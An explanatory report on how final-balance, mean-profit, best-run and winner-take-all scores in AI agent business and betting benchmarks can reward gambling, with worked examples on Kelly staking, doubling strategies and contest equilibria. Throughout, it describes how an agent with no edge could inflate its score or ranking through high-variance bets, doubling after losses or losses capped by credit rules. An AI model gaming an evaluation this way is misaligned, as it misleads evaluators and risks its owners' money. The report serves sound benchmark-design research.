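# How profit scores and rankings reward gambling by AI agents, and which scores prevent it

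## What do profit scores measure, and when is a strategy a gamble?

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to search, send messages, place orders and read the results. Since 2025, researchers have tested such agents by giving them a business, a betting account or a trading account to manage, often for a simulated year, and scoring them by the money they hold at the end. A run is one complete play of such a test, from the starting money to the final balance. Under this kind of scoring, an agent can sometimes raise its score, or its chance of finishing first, by taking large gambles that are worth nothing on average. Gamblers, fund managers and economists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, and much of the theory comes from them.

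Suppose a steady agent and a lottery agent each start every run with 100. The steady agent always ends with 110. The lottery agent ends with 600 one time in six and with nothing the other five times. Over six runs with average luck, the lottery agent puts in 600 and takes out 600, so its expected profit is zero. The steady agent puts in the same 600 and takes out 660. Yet on a list of the best single results, the lottery agent's 600 ranks far above the steady agent's 110.

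### Final balance, mean, best run and rank

The simplest score is the final balance of one run. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million, and is graded on its cash at the end. Designers still have to decide which assets to count. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated year of running a vending machine, counts only the bank balance. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated cross-border shop, also counts unsold stock at a discounted value.

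Most benchmarks use a mean-profit score, which averages the final balance or profit over several runs. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had each of 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, five times, and used mean year-end assets as the main score. It rightly kept bankrupt runs in the average. Dropping them would raise the lottery agent's mean from 100 to 600.

Five runs are not many, though. The lottery agent needs only one win in five to average 120 and beat the steady agent, and the chance of at least one win is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. With ten runs it needs at least two wins, and the chance of that is still about 52%. "The mean" can therefore refer to either a strategy's true average over endlessly many runs or its average over the few runs in a test. The lottery agent has the lower true average, but it is more likely than not to have the higher average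 in a test of five or ten runs.

A third score is the agent's best run, which is rarely the official score but often the one people remember. It can hide how badly an agent does on average. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), where agents bet on a season of English football, GPT-5.4 returned +34.1% in its best run but −7.9% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned +33.7% in its best run but −66.0% on average.

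Finally, a ranking shows the order of the agents' profits but not the amounts. Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between AI models, drew attention mainly as a ranking. In a winner-take-all ranking, only first place counts, so finishing second is no better than going bankrupt. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) studies a mathematical version in which each player watches a randomly moving balance and decides when to stop, with bankruptcy at zero. When there is one prize and the balance has no tendency to rise or fall, the highest balance at which any player stops in equilibrium is the starting money times the number of players. For six agents with 100 each, that is 600.

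### Why designers score in money

Most tests of language models give a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%. With money, "there's no ceiling", said Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the testing company Andon Labs, in *Reality*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. His co-founder Axel Backlund added that on many percentage-scored tests, the gap between 92% and 93% means nothing because the tests are faulty and noisy. In the vending-machine test, top models earn a small fraction of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in the year, according to the research group Epoch AI.

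Profit scores also need no person or second AI model to grade the work. KellyBench, for example, calculates its score from match results and bookmakers' odds. Pan and colleagues give a further reason to use profit in business tests. A shopkeeper's decisions take effect late and interact with one another, so a single order or price change is hard to grade, but final profit captures their combined outcome. Profit also resembles what an owner would want from an agent running a real shop.

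The money an agent has at the end of a run is only one draw from the range of sums it could have ended with, and the agent has some control over how wide that range is.

### Six ways to play with 100

Four more agents show the range of strategies. The idle agent places no bets. The insurer collects a premium of 20 in every run and pays out 120 when a disaster strikes, which happens one run in six. The leveraged agent borrows 200, adds its own 100, and buys 300 worth of an asset that is equally likely to rise by 20%, stay flat or fall by 20%. The bold agent stakes 60 on an even-money bet that wins five times in six.

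| Agent | Possible final balances | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | always 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Steady | always 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Lottery | 600 (1 in 6), 0 (5 in 6) | 100 | 0 | 224 |
| Insurer | 120 (5 in 6), 0 (1 in 6) | 100 | 120 | 45 |
| Leveraged | 160, 100 or 40 (1 in 3 each) | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Bold | 160 (5 in 6), 40 (1 in 6) | 140 | 160 | 45 |

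The mean weights each balance by its probability. The median is the middle result, with half the runs at or above it and half at or below. For the lottery agent, the mean is 100 and the median is zero, so its typical run ends with nothing and one rare run offsets the losses in all the others.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The standard deviation is its square root, which is in units of money. For the lottery agent, the variance is 1/6 × 500² + 5/6 × 100² = 50,000, and the standard deviation is about 224. A strategy has high variance if its final balance differs widely from run to run.

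Skew is the lopsidedness of the outcomes. The lottery agent has positive skew because its rare results are large gains. The insurer has negative skew because its usual result is a small profit and its rare result is a disaster. Negative skew is easy to miss in a short test. In 40% of five-run tests, the disaster never happens. The insurer then ends all five runs with a balance of 120, so its results show no spread and a better mean than the steady agent's, even though its expected profit is zero.

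Edge is the expected profit per unit staked. The bold agent stakes 60, and wins 60 with probability 5/6 or loses 60 with probability 1/6. Its expected profit is 40, so its edge is two thirds, though real edges are far smaller. The lottery agent's bet has an edge of zero, which makes it a fair bet. Most bets at a casino or bookmaker have a negative edge because the house keeps a margin.

Leverage means holding positions larger than one's own money. The leveraged agent invests 100 of its own money and 200 it has borrowed, so a 20% move in the asset becomes a 60% gain or loss. Its mean outcome is still 100, the same as without the loan, because leverage multiplies the asset's expected return, which here is zero. Any interest on the loan would push the mean below 100, and a fall of one third in the asset would lose all of the agent's own money.

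That last event is ruin, which means losing the whole starting balance, or so much that play cannot continue. The exact rule varies by environment. A CEO-Bench run ends when cash falls below zero, and a Vending-Bench 2 run ends when the agent fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A ruined agent loses every later chance to earn, as well as the money.

### Skill, luck and the choice of risk

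A high final balance can come from skill, luck or a decision to take more risk. Skill means the ability to find bets or decisions with a positive edge and to size them so that money grows over many runs. In a single run, luck is the difference between the final balance and the starting 100 plus the strategy's expected profit. The lottery agent has an expected profit of zero, so its final balance of 600 includes 500 from luck. The bold agent has an expected profit of 40, so good luck added 20 if it ends with 160, and bad luck cost it 100 if it ends with 40.

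The choice of risk is not a separate term in this sum, but it sets how large the luck term can become, in either direction. An agent can therefore choose how much luck will affect its score, and an agent with no edge may have good reason to make that effect large. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete and each firm's performance is a random draw with its own mean and variance. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. First place among many competitors may therefore be evidence of risk-taking more than of merit.

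High variance alone does not show that an agent is gambling. The bold agent's balances are the insurer's with 40 added to each, so the two have the same standard deviation and the same skew, even though the bold agent has found an excellent bet and the insurer has found nothing.

Variance can also come from errors that involve no decision to gamble, such as an agent forgetting its stock. In *Vending-Bench*, the first version of the vending-machine test, Backlund and Petersson (2025) found high variance between runs because every model had some runs in which it broke down, for instance when it misread a delivery schedule.

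Designers can instead remove much of the luck from an environment by giving it fixed rules, but I don't think this removes all of it. In Fan and colleagues' E-Commerce Bench, fixed rules determine what customers buy and what suppliers will accept, and the paper concludes that differences in outcome come from the agent's policy, not chance. But the agent can't see true demand or suppliers' costs, so a large order based on a guess is still a bet, and four of the eighteen models went bankrupt in some of their runs but not in others.

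A model can also win a profit ranking by taking little risk. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, AI models started 15 real businesses, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on average profit with no sales and a loss of $89 per business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven sales and lost about $203 per business. Over 77 hours, the ranking probably depended more on how little each model spent than on how well it could trade.

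An evaluator who sees only balances has to infer which kind of agent produced them. A balance of 160 could come from the bold agent, which reaches it five times in six, or from the leveraged agent, which reaches it one time in three. If the two kinds are equally common, an agent that ends one run at 160 has about a 71% chance of being the bold one. If it ends five runs in a row at 160, the chance rises to about 99%. Records of what the agent did can show which kind it is sooner, which is why Pan and colleagues trace each shop's gains and losses to particular actions.

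A strategy is a gamble if the agent could have had the same or a better mean with less spread. By this standard the lottery agent, the insurer and the leveraged agent are all gambling, since each could have done nothing and kept the same mean of 100. The bold agent is not gambling, because none of the safer strategies in the table comes near its mean of 140. A good bet is also a gamble if the stake is too large. If the bold agent staked all 100 on its bet, its mean would rise to 167, but it would lose everything in one run in six. An agent that repeatedly staked all its money this way would soon be broke.

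### Two tests for a remedy

Finance has faced the same design problem with fund managers. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll, Spiegel and colleagues, 2007) shows that managers can game the popular measures of performance, but that under certain conditions there is a measure they can't game. Rácz explains that under such a measure, managers gain nothing merely from knowing the formula, and only real information or skill raises their scores. A remedy for AI tests has to meet both requirements.

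The first test of a remedy is whether it removes the gain from gambling. An agent with no edge can sit idle or play like the lottery agent, the insurer or the leveraged agent. If any of those three strategies gives it a higher expected score or a better chance of winning the prize than sitting idle, the score still rewards gambling.

The second test is whether the remedy still ranks the more skilful agent higher within a practical number of runs. The steady agent should finish above the idle one, and the bold agent above both. A score that penalised every movement in the balance would easily pass the first test but fail this one, because it would rank the idle agent level with the steady agent and place the bold agent, which has the best bet of the six, near the bottom.

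## Why can a score based on average profit favour reckless betting?

The expected profit from a bet is the edge times the stake. An even-money bet that wins 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2, because a stake of 1 wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4. An agent that has 100 can expect to make 4 if it stakes 20, and 20 if it stakes all 100. Expected profit rises in proportion to the stake, so an agent maximises its average profit on such a bet by staking everything it has, and more if the rules let it borrow.

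Hsieh and Barmish (2017) point out in *On Kelly Betting* that maximising expected final wealth means staking everything in every round, even if an even-money bet wins only slightly more than half the time. With a 51% chance of winning each round, a bettor who does this for 20 rounds has an expected final wealth of 1.49 times the starting money, but only about one chance in 700,000 of having any money left.

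Even a bettor who plans ahead will stake everything on a favourable bet in every round if the goal is the highest expected final balance. Ferguson shows this in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* by working backwards through 20 days of a bet that wins two times in three. On the last day, staking everything gives the highest expected balance, 4/3 of whatever the bettor then has. The day before, the bettor therefore wants to carry the highest expected balance into the last day, which again means staking everything, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. After 20 days, the mean balance is 315 times the starting money, but the chance of having anything left is 0.03%.

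### Twenty rounds of the 60% bet

With the 60% bet, staking everything in each of 20 rounds multiplies the money by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, on average. But the bettor has to win all 20 rounds to finish with any money, and the probability of that is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. A bettor who does so finishes with about a million times the starting money, and everyone else finishes with nothing.

The table shows what happens to bettors who stake a fixed share of their current balance in each of the 20 rounds. Balances are multiples of the starting money.

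| Share staked each round | Mean final balance | Median final balance | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.35 | 76% |
| 20% | 2.19 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 40% | 4.66 | 0.95 | 42% |
| 60% | 9.65 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 100% | 38.3 | 0 | 0.004% |

The mean rises all the way down the table, but the median is highest at a 20% stake. It is lower at larger stakes because a win and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel out. One win and one loss leave 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of the money at a 40% stake, and 0.96 at a 20% stake. A bettor who stakes more therefore needs a larger surplus of wins to break even.

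### The Kelly stake

The 20% stake in the table is the Kelly stake, the fraction of one's money to bet each time so that it grows fastest in the long run. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips on baseball games over an unreliable wire. Kelly saw that staking everything on every bet would maximise the gambler's expected capital, but that after many bets the gambler would "probably be broke".

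To find a better stake, suppose the gambler bets a fraction f of the current balance in every round and wins each round with probability p. A win multiplies the balance by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses,

final balance = starting balance × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Dividing by the number of rounds, n, gives the growth per round, which is (W/n) log(1 + f) + (L/n) log(1 − f). Over many rounds the share of wins settles at p and the share of losses at 1 − p, so the growth rate approaches

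g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest where its slope is zero, which is where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Multiplying out gives p − pf = 1 − p + f − pf, and therefore

f = 2p − 1.

When an even-money bet wins with probability p = 0.6, staking 20% of the balance each round gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2% a round. Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. With larger stakes, the balance shrinks in the long run, even though each bet makes a profit on average.

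When a winning bet pays r per unit staked instead of 1, the same steps give f = (rp − (1 − p))/r, which Grady and colleagues use to explain KellyBench. The numerator is the edge, so the Kelly stake is the edge divided by the odds. If the edge is zero or negative, the Kelly stake is zero.

Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler using this stake will eventually overtake a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction of their money, and then stay ahead. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of rounds, the best stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

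The Kelly stake is not cautious either. Hsieh and Barmish give the example of an even-money bet that wins 99% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 98% of the balance. Over 252 bets there is a 92% chance of at least one loss, and a single loss takes 98% of the balance.

A more common problem is that the formula needs the true probability, and a real bettor has only an estimate. A bettor who thinks the 60% bet wins 70% of the time will stake 40% of their money, and the table shows that the median result for that stake is below the starting money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) tested several staking rules on AI models' forecasts. Kelly staking treated each model's disagreement with the market as a true edge, which made some bets far too large, and many of the models lost everything. Many gamblers protect themselves by staking only part of the Kelly amount. In the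 60% game, half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the full stake's growth rate.

### Who receives the average?

Average profit is a sensible goal for some owners. Suppose one owner collects the results of 100 bettors who start with 100 each and stake everything for three rounds, each betting on a separate coin. About 22 will survive with 800 each, so the owner turns 10,000 into roughly 17,000. The survivors' winnings more than cover the others' losses. An owner with a single bettor has no other winnings to offset a loss, and will probably end with nothing.

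Pooling also fails if the bettors win and lose together. If five copies of a model bet on the same football matches, their results aren't independent. Grady and colleagues note that all KellyBench runs share one season's match schedule, so their statistical tests may overstate the certainty of the differences between models.

Kelly gave another case in which maximising the mean is right. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should take the bet with the highest expected value each week, because a loss doesn't shrink the next week's stake. A vending-machine business is partly like this, because extra cash won't sell more drinks once the machine is full. An average-profit score favours staking everything most strongly in betting and trading tests, where an agent can put all its winnings into the next position.

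When earnings don't compound, ruin can lower the mean profit over a long enough run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take a short route through a crowd or a longer, safe one. The short route earns 90 points per trip but carries a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot, and the safe route earns 80. The short route has the higher average for a single trip, about 89 points, but a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total from 23 trips onwards.

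People also bet recklessly when the payment rule gives them little reason to. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin they knew would land heads 60% of the time. Participants kept their final balance up to a maximum, which turned out to be $250. Betting a steady 10% to 20% of their balance on heads would have given them a 95% chance of reaching the maximum and an expected payment of just under $240, so larger stakes could hardly have improved the payment. Yet 18 participants staked everything on a single flip, some of them on tails, and 28% went bust. Bankruptcies in an AI test are therefore weak evidence that the score caused them.

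### What five runs reveal

Benchmarks commonly run each model five times. Andon Labs averages five runs in Vending-Bench 2, and KellyBench also uses five. How a reckless bettor scores over five runs depends on how likely the gamble is to succeed.

If the test lasts 20 rounds, a bettor who stakes everything each round has about a 1 in 5,500 chance of surviving at least one of the five runs. The bettor will almost certainly average zero and come last, despite having the highest true mean in the table.

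*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap with a trained agent. The agent started with a balance of 100. In each of 1,000 rounds it chose what share of its balance to invest, and a fair coin decided whether the invested money grew by 50% or shrank by 40%. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts behaviour by trial and error to raise a reward, here the profit from each round. In 100 runs after training, its median balance was close to zero and its mean was 115. In a million runs, its mean was about 48,010. A second agent, trained on the logarithm of its balance, had a mean of 15,883 in 100 runs. The second agent looks far better in 100 runs, and it takes a much larger sample to show that the first has the higher average.

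Reckless betting over a few rounds often wins in small tests. A bettor who stakes everything on the 60% bet for three rounds ends with a mean of 1.2³ = 1.73 times the starting money. Each run has a 0.6³, or 21.6%, chance of surviving, and a surviving run ends with eight times the starting money. The chance that at least one of five runs survives is 1 − 0.784⁵, or about 70%, and a single survivor lifts the five-run average to 1.6. A Kelly bettor has a mean of 1.12 after three rounds, and their five-run average very rarely reaches 1.6. The reckless bettor therefore wins the comparison about 70% of the time, usually with three or four of the five runs ending in bankruptcy.

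With four rounds, the chance of at least one survivor falls to 50%, but one survivor is enough to bring the average to 3.2. A five-run test favours gambles that succeed perhaps one time in five or ten and pay enough to cover the failures. A bettor can also stop after three lucky rounds, or go on with small stakes, and keep most of the gain.

Tests of AI agents are noisy even without betting. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst runs, even though each share was an average over 500 tasks. A profit test yields only one final balance per run, and a single lucky balance can raise the average by any amount. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes that when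 agents rank close together on public leaderboards, there is often too little evidence to call one better than another.

### The doubling strategy

A doubling strategy, which gamblers call the martingale, wins often but occasionally loses a lot, unlike the gambles so far. The gambler stakes 1, doubles the stake after each loss, and goes back to 1 after a win. Each win leaves a total profit of 1 since the previous win, however many losses came in between. For example, a gambler who loses 1, 2 and 4 then stakes 8, and winning that bet leaves a profit of 1.

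The strategy fails when the gambler runs out of money. A gambler with 1,023 can cover ten losses in a row, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. If each bet is a fair coin toss, the probability of ten straight losses is 1 in 1,024. A cycle therefore gains 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and loses 1,023 with probability 1/1,024, so its expected profit is zero.

Suppose a run of the test lasts 100 cycles. The gambler has a (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or 91%, chance of getting through all of them, and then gains 100 on a starting balance of 1,023, or 9.8%. In a five-run test, the chance that every run ends this way is 61%. An evaluator would then see five identical gains of 9.8% and no bankruptcies, and could easily mistake the gambler for a steady, skilful agent. The evaluator would need 31 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

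A gambler can be likely to make a profit even when the odds are against them. *The martingale index* (Dimitrov and Shafer, 2025) gives a general formula for the expected profit of a cycle, 1 − (1 + a)^N, where a is the house's advantage and N is the number of losses the gambler can afford. In European roulette, a is 1/37, so with N = 10 the gambler loses about 0.31 per cycle on average. Over a run of up to 100 cycles, the expected loss is about 29, or nearly 3% of the starting balance. The chance of a 9.8% gain is still 88%, and the chance of five such gains in five runs is 53%.

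The most famous example of doubling outside a casino is Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling* examined trading in Japanese stock-index futures and found that Leeson kept enlarging his position as prices fell. Until October 1993 he always won his losses back, but by February 1995 he had lost US$1.4 billion. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a doubler's high, smooth returns look like great skill until disaster comes. Leeson's own record is an imperfect example because he also hid losses in a secret account and falsified trades, so some of the profits his managers admired were fake.

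The collapse of Barings shows how much harm a trader who keeps doubling his bets after losses can do before anyone looks at his positions. In an AI test, the evaluator has a record of every bet and can easily spot a stake that doubles after each loss, which can't be seen from the final balances.

### When a bet with no edge raises the score

Doubling the stake does not raise the true mean profit of an agent with no edge. If the edge is zero, the expected profit is zero whatever the stake, even if the stake changes from round to round. If the edge is negative, every extra unit staked lowers the expected profit. Scoring by the true mean therefore rewards overbetting only when an agent has found a good bet.

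Such an agent can gain when the published score differs from the true mean. Using few runs is the mildest case because it doesn't change the expected score. At fair odds, the doubler still makes no profit on average across all possible five-run tests. But most of those tests show a gain, so the doubler will usually finish above an idle agent. This matters when someone uses the scores to pick a winner, and it matters more if there is a prize for first place.

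Reporting the best run raises the expected score itself. Suppose an agent stakes an amount s on one fair coin toss in each of five runs. Its best run is a loss only if it loses all five tosses, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The expected profit of the best run is therefore 31/32 × s − 1/32 × s, or about 0.94s. If the bet wins only 45% of the time, the expected profit of the best run is still about 0.90s. An idle agent's best run has a profit of zero, so an agent can raise its expected score even with a bet that loses money on average, and the largest stake raises it most.

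In KellyBench, ranking the models by best run instead of average return would lift Gemini 3.1 Pro from fourth of five to second. The choice of measure can matter a lot even on tests where scores are capped at 100%. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

Recording every loss as a profit of zero has the same effect, and adding more runs does not fix it. The lottery agent, which gains 500 one time in six, then has an expected score of about 83, and the insurer, which gains 20 five times in six, has one of about 17. Both beat the idle agent, although neither has any edge.

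Averaging percentage returns can also understate losses when the amount invested varies. Dimitrov and Shafer give the example of an executive who puts 1 into a project. The project has a one-in-four chance of gaining 1 at once. Otherwise it needs another 3, after which it has a two-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-three chance of losing all 4. The expected profit is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 4, a loss of 0.25. As percentages of the money put in, the three results are +100%, +25% and −100%, which average +12.5% when weighted by their probabilities. The loss of 4 counts no more than a loss of the initial 1 would, because it is divided by the larger amount invested. Dividing every run's profit by the same starting balance avoids this error.

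An environment's credit rules can limit an agent's losses before its profit is scored. Suppose the leveraged agent borrows 900 instead of 200 and buys 1,000 worth of the same asset. After repaying the loan, it has 300 if the asset rises by 20% and 100 if it stays flat. If the asset falls by 20%, the agent owes 100 more than it has. If the rules close the account at zero, the agent's mean balance is (300 + 100 + 0)/3 = 133, so it has an expected profit of 33 on an asset with no expected return. The lender bears the remaining loss, though a simulation may not include an actual lender.

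Bitcoin Magazine's *Martingale Betting* applies this to a doubling strategy that loses $0.41 a round on average. If someone else covers half of the disastrous loss when it comes, the same strategy gains $0.29 a round. Recording the unpaid debt as a balance of −100 fixes the borrowing example by bringing the mean back to 100.

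## Why does a winner-take-all ranking reward gambles with no expected gain?

An agent with no edge cannot raise its expected profit by gambling, but it can raise its chance of finishing first. Suppose it has to beat the steady agent, which turns 100 into 110 in every run. If it doesn't bet, it ends with 100 and always loses. If it takes a fair bet that leaves it with either 111 or nothing, its final balance must still average 100, so it has a 100/111 chance, or about 90%, of ending with 111 and beating the steady agent.

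The bet works because the size of a defeat doesn't affect a winner-take-all ranking. An agent with 100 already loses to an agent with 110, so losing all 100 wouldn't make its result any worse.

Averaging over several runs weakens this advantage but doesn't remove it. If the gambler makes the same bet in each of five runs, it has the higher average whenever all five bets win, which happens 59% of the time.

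The steady agent can gamble too. A fair bet that raises its 110 to 112 succeeds 98% of the time, and its rival then needs 113 to win. Economists have worked out where this escalation ends.

### A contest in which every player can gamble

Seel and Strack (2012) model such contests in *Gambling in Contests*, starting with the example of a casino tournament. Players pay a fixed sum to enter, receive chips and bet them on the casino's games. Whoever has the most chips at the end takes the entry money, minus the organiser's fee.

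Nutz and Zhang study the same model with any set of prizes. In the single-prize case, each of n players starts with the same amount of money, x0. Each player's balance then follows an independent Brownian motion, a path that moves up and down at random in a continuous stream of tiny steps. Players see only their own balance and choose when to stop, but a player whose balance reaches zero is bankrupt and has to stop. Once everyone has stopped, the player with the highest balance wins the prize.

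The average change in the balance per unit of time, called the drift, corresponds to the edge. If the drift is zero, continuing to play is like making a long series of fair bets, and a player can produce any spread of final balances that averages x0 by choosing when to stop. For example, a player who starts with 100 and stops only at 111 or zero recreates the 90% bet.

The solution has to be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only its own, so the players can't all stop at the start. If five of six players stop with 100, the sixth can play on until it has 101 or nothing. It then wins 99% of the time, compared with one time in six if it stops too. Disliking risk doesn't change this, because the only outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it, so even a cautious player does best by maximising its chance of winning.

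### Deriving the equilibrium

Let P(x) be the chance that a player who stops with balance x finishes first, and F(x) the chance that a player ends with x or less. The drift is zero for now.

In equilibrium, players never tie. If several players were likely to stop at exactly 150, one of them could play on to 150.01 and turn a tie into a win at almost no risk. A player could likewise avoid a tie at zero by stopping just above it. Final balances must therefore spread smoothly over a range, and a balance of zero never wins, so P(0) = 0.

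Next, P(x) has to rise in a straight line over that range. Otherwise, some fair bet within the range would change a player's chance of winning, and players would not be willing to stop at every balance in it. Suppose P(150) were below the average of P(100) and P(200). A player with 150 would then do better to toss a fair coin for 100 or 200, so nobody would stop at 150. If P(150) were above that average, a player would do better to keep 150 than to take the coin toss, and players would avoid ending at 100 or 200.

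Two points fix the line. It starts at P(0) = 0. And because the n players are identical, each wins with probability 1/n. They are indifferent between playing on and stopping at once, so stopping at x0 must also win with probability 1/n. This gives

P(x) = x/(n·x0),

which reaches 1 at x = n·x0. Nobody has a reason to play on beyond that balance.

A player with balance x finishes first if all n − 1 rivals end below x, which has probability F(x)^(n−1). Setting this equal to P(x) gives

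F(x) = (x/(n·x0))^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and n·x0.

No other strategy does better against these rivals. A player who finishes with x has at most an x/(n·x0) chance of winning. With fair bets, the average of x cannot exceed x0, so the player's overall chance of winning cannot exceed 1/n.

With two players who start with 100, the formula makes every balance between 0 and 200 equally likely. Seel and Strack give a simple way to play this strategy. The player draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 40, and plays until the balance has risen or fallen by that amount, to 140 or 60. With six players, a player can follow the formula by buying a lottery ticket that costs 100 and pays 600 × U⁵, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The average payout is 100, so the ticket is fair, but half the tickets pay less than 19.

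### Results without any skill

Setting F(x) to one half gives the median balance, n·x0/2^(n−1). The chance that all n players end at or below x is F(x)^n, which gives the winner an average balance of n²·x0/(2n − 1). The table shows the results for players who start with 100.

| Players | Median balance | Chance of ending above 100 | Chance of losing 90% or more | Winner's average balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
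| 2 | 100 | 50% | 5% | 133 |
| 3 | 75 | 42% | 18% | 180 |
| 6 | 19 | 30% | 44% | 327 |
| 10 | 2 | 23% | 60% | 526 |
| 20 | under 0.01 | 15% | 76% | 1,026 |

The mean balance is 100 in every row, and no player has an edge. As the field grows, the typical player ends with less and the winner with more. A player has to beat all the others to win, so a larger field makes a huge profit more useful relative to a moderate one.

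Nutz and Zhang's formulas also give the average balance at each rank. With six players, the averages from first place to last are 327, 164, 73, 27, 8 and 1. If the six played again, each would have an expected balance of 100, including the previous winner. But someone who saw this leaderboard would probably think the top agent was twice as good as the second and far better than the rest.

An idle agent that keeps its 100 among five such gamblers wins one time in six, because P(100) = 1/6. Gambling beats staying idle only when the rivals gamble too little. But agents that are trying to win won't all stay idle, since any one of them could take first place almost every time with a tiny gamble.

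### Mildly bad odds do the most damage

Most available bets lose money on average. Seel and Strack found that players in a winner-take-all contest gamble anyway, and that the average loss is largest when the odds are only slightly bad. Better odds reduce the loss on each bet, but they also make high balances easier to reach, so everyone aims higher and plays for longer. If the odds are terrible, players stop early and keep most of their money.

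Suppose six players each start with 100 and make even-money bets of 2 until they choose to stop. By Seel and Strack's formula, they end with about 91 on average if the edge is −0.1%, about 60 if it is −2.7% (as for red at European roulette), and about 73 if it is −10%. The winner of the roulette contest still finishes with about 135 on average, so a list of winners would show a profit of about 35% from a game in which the average player loses about 40%.

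These losses are large because the players pay the casino's margin on many small bets. If the environment allows large stakes, a few big bets can produce a similar spread of results at a lower cost. Where the worst case falls also depends on the number of players and the volatility of the bets. Seel and Strack's 2012 draft places it at a slightly negative drift, while the abstract of the published version, *Gambling in contests* (2013), refers to an intermediate negative value.

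Seel and Strack note that paying players in proportion to their final balance would avoid the problem. A player who cared only about the average balance would refuse every bet that loses money on average.

*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) tested the theory on 240 students. Each student watched a balance that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 four times a second, and could stop it at any point within 90 seconds. The students played in pairs, and whoever stopped at the higher balance won €1.50. The chance of an upward step was 49.6%, 47% or 33.8%, depending on the group.

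| Chance of an upward step | Predicted average in the contest | Actual average in the contest | Actual average without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| 47% | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| 33.8% | 14.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 |

Students lost the most on average at the middle odds, as predicted. But they also played rounds without a rival, in which their chance of winning €1.50 was their final balance divided by 30. The best strategy in those rounds was to stop at once and keep the full 15, but most students in the first two groups kept playing, and their average losses followed the same pattern as in the contest. The experiment therefore confirms that people gamble in such contests, but it gives little evidence that the contest causes the gambling. Embrey and colleagues think some of the students simply liked taking risks.

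### Leaders and followers

Players in the Seel–Strack contest can't see one another's balances, but with a live leaderboard, an agent can wait to see whether it needs to gamble. Suppose one roulette spin remains, the leader has 110 and the follower has 60. If the follower does nothing, it is certain to lose. If it stakes all 60 on red, it has an 18/37 (49%) chance of ending with 120. The bet loses 1.6 on average, but a follower that cares only about first place should take it.

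Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* studies a contest between two players who can change how much their relative position fluctuates but not its average. It shows that patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. According to Seel and Strack's summary, both players gamble while the contest is close, and the leader switches to playing safe once its lead is large enough.

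The same holds for contests with several rounds and contests with handicaps. In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) advise a contestant in a weak position to maximise variability and one in a strong position to minimise it. A contestant in between may do best with moderate variability.

A risky move may also change a player's average progress. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models this possibility in a race between two players. Each player can advance at a steady pace or make a risky move, which may be faster or slower on average. Whoever is ahead can win at any moment, with a constant probability per unit of time, and both players pay a running cost until they quit or the race ends.

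In Liu's solution, the follower always makes the risky move, however poor its average, and quits if the gap becomes too wide. The leader never makes the risky move if it is no faster on average than the steady pace, and always makes it if it is much faster. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader makes it only when the follower is close to quitting, because the lead is then large enough that a bad result is unlikely to let the follower catch up, and a good result makes the follower quit.

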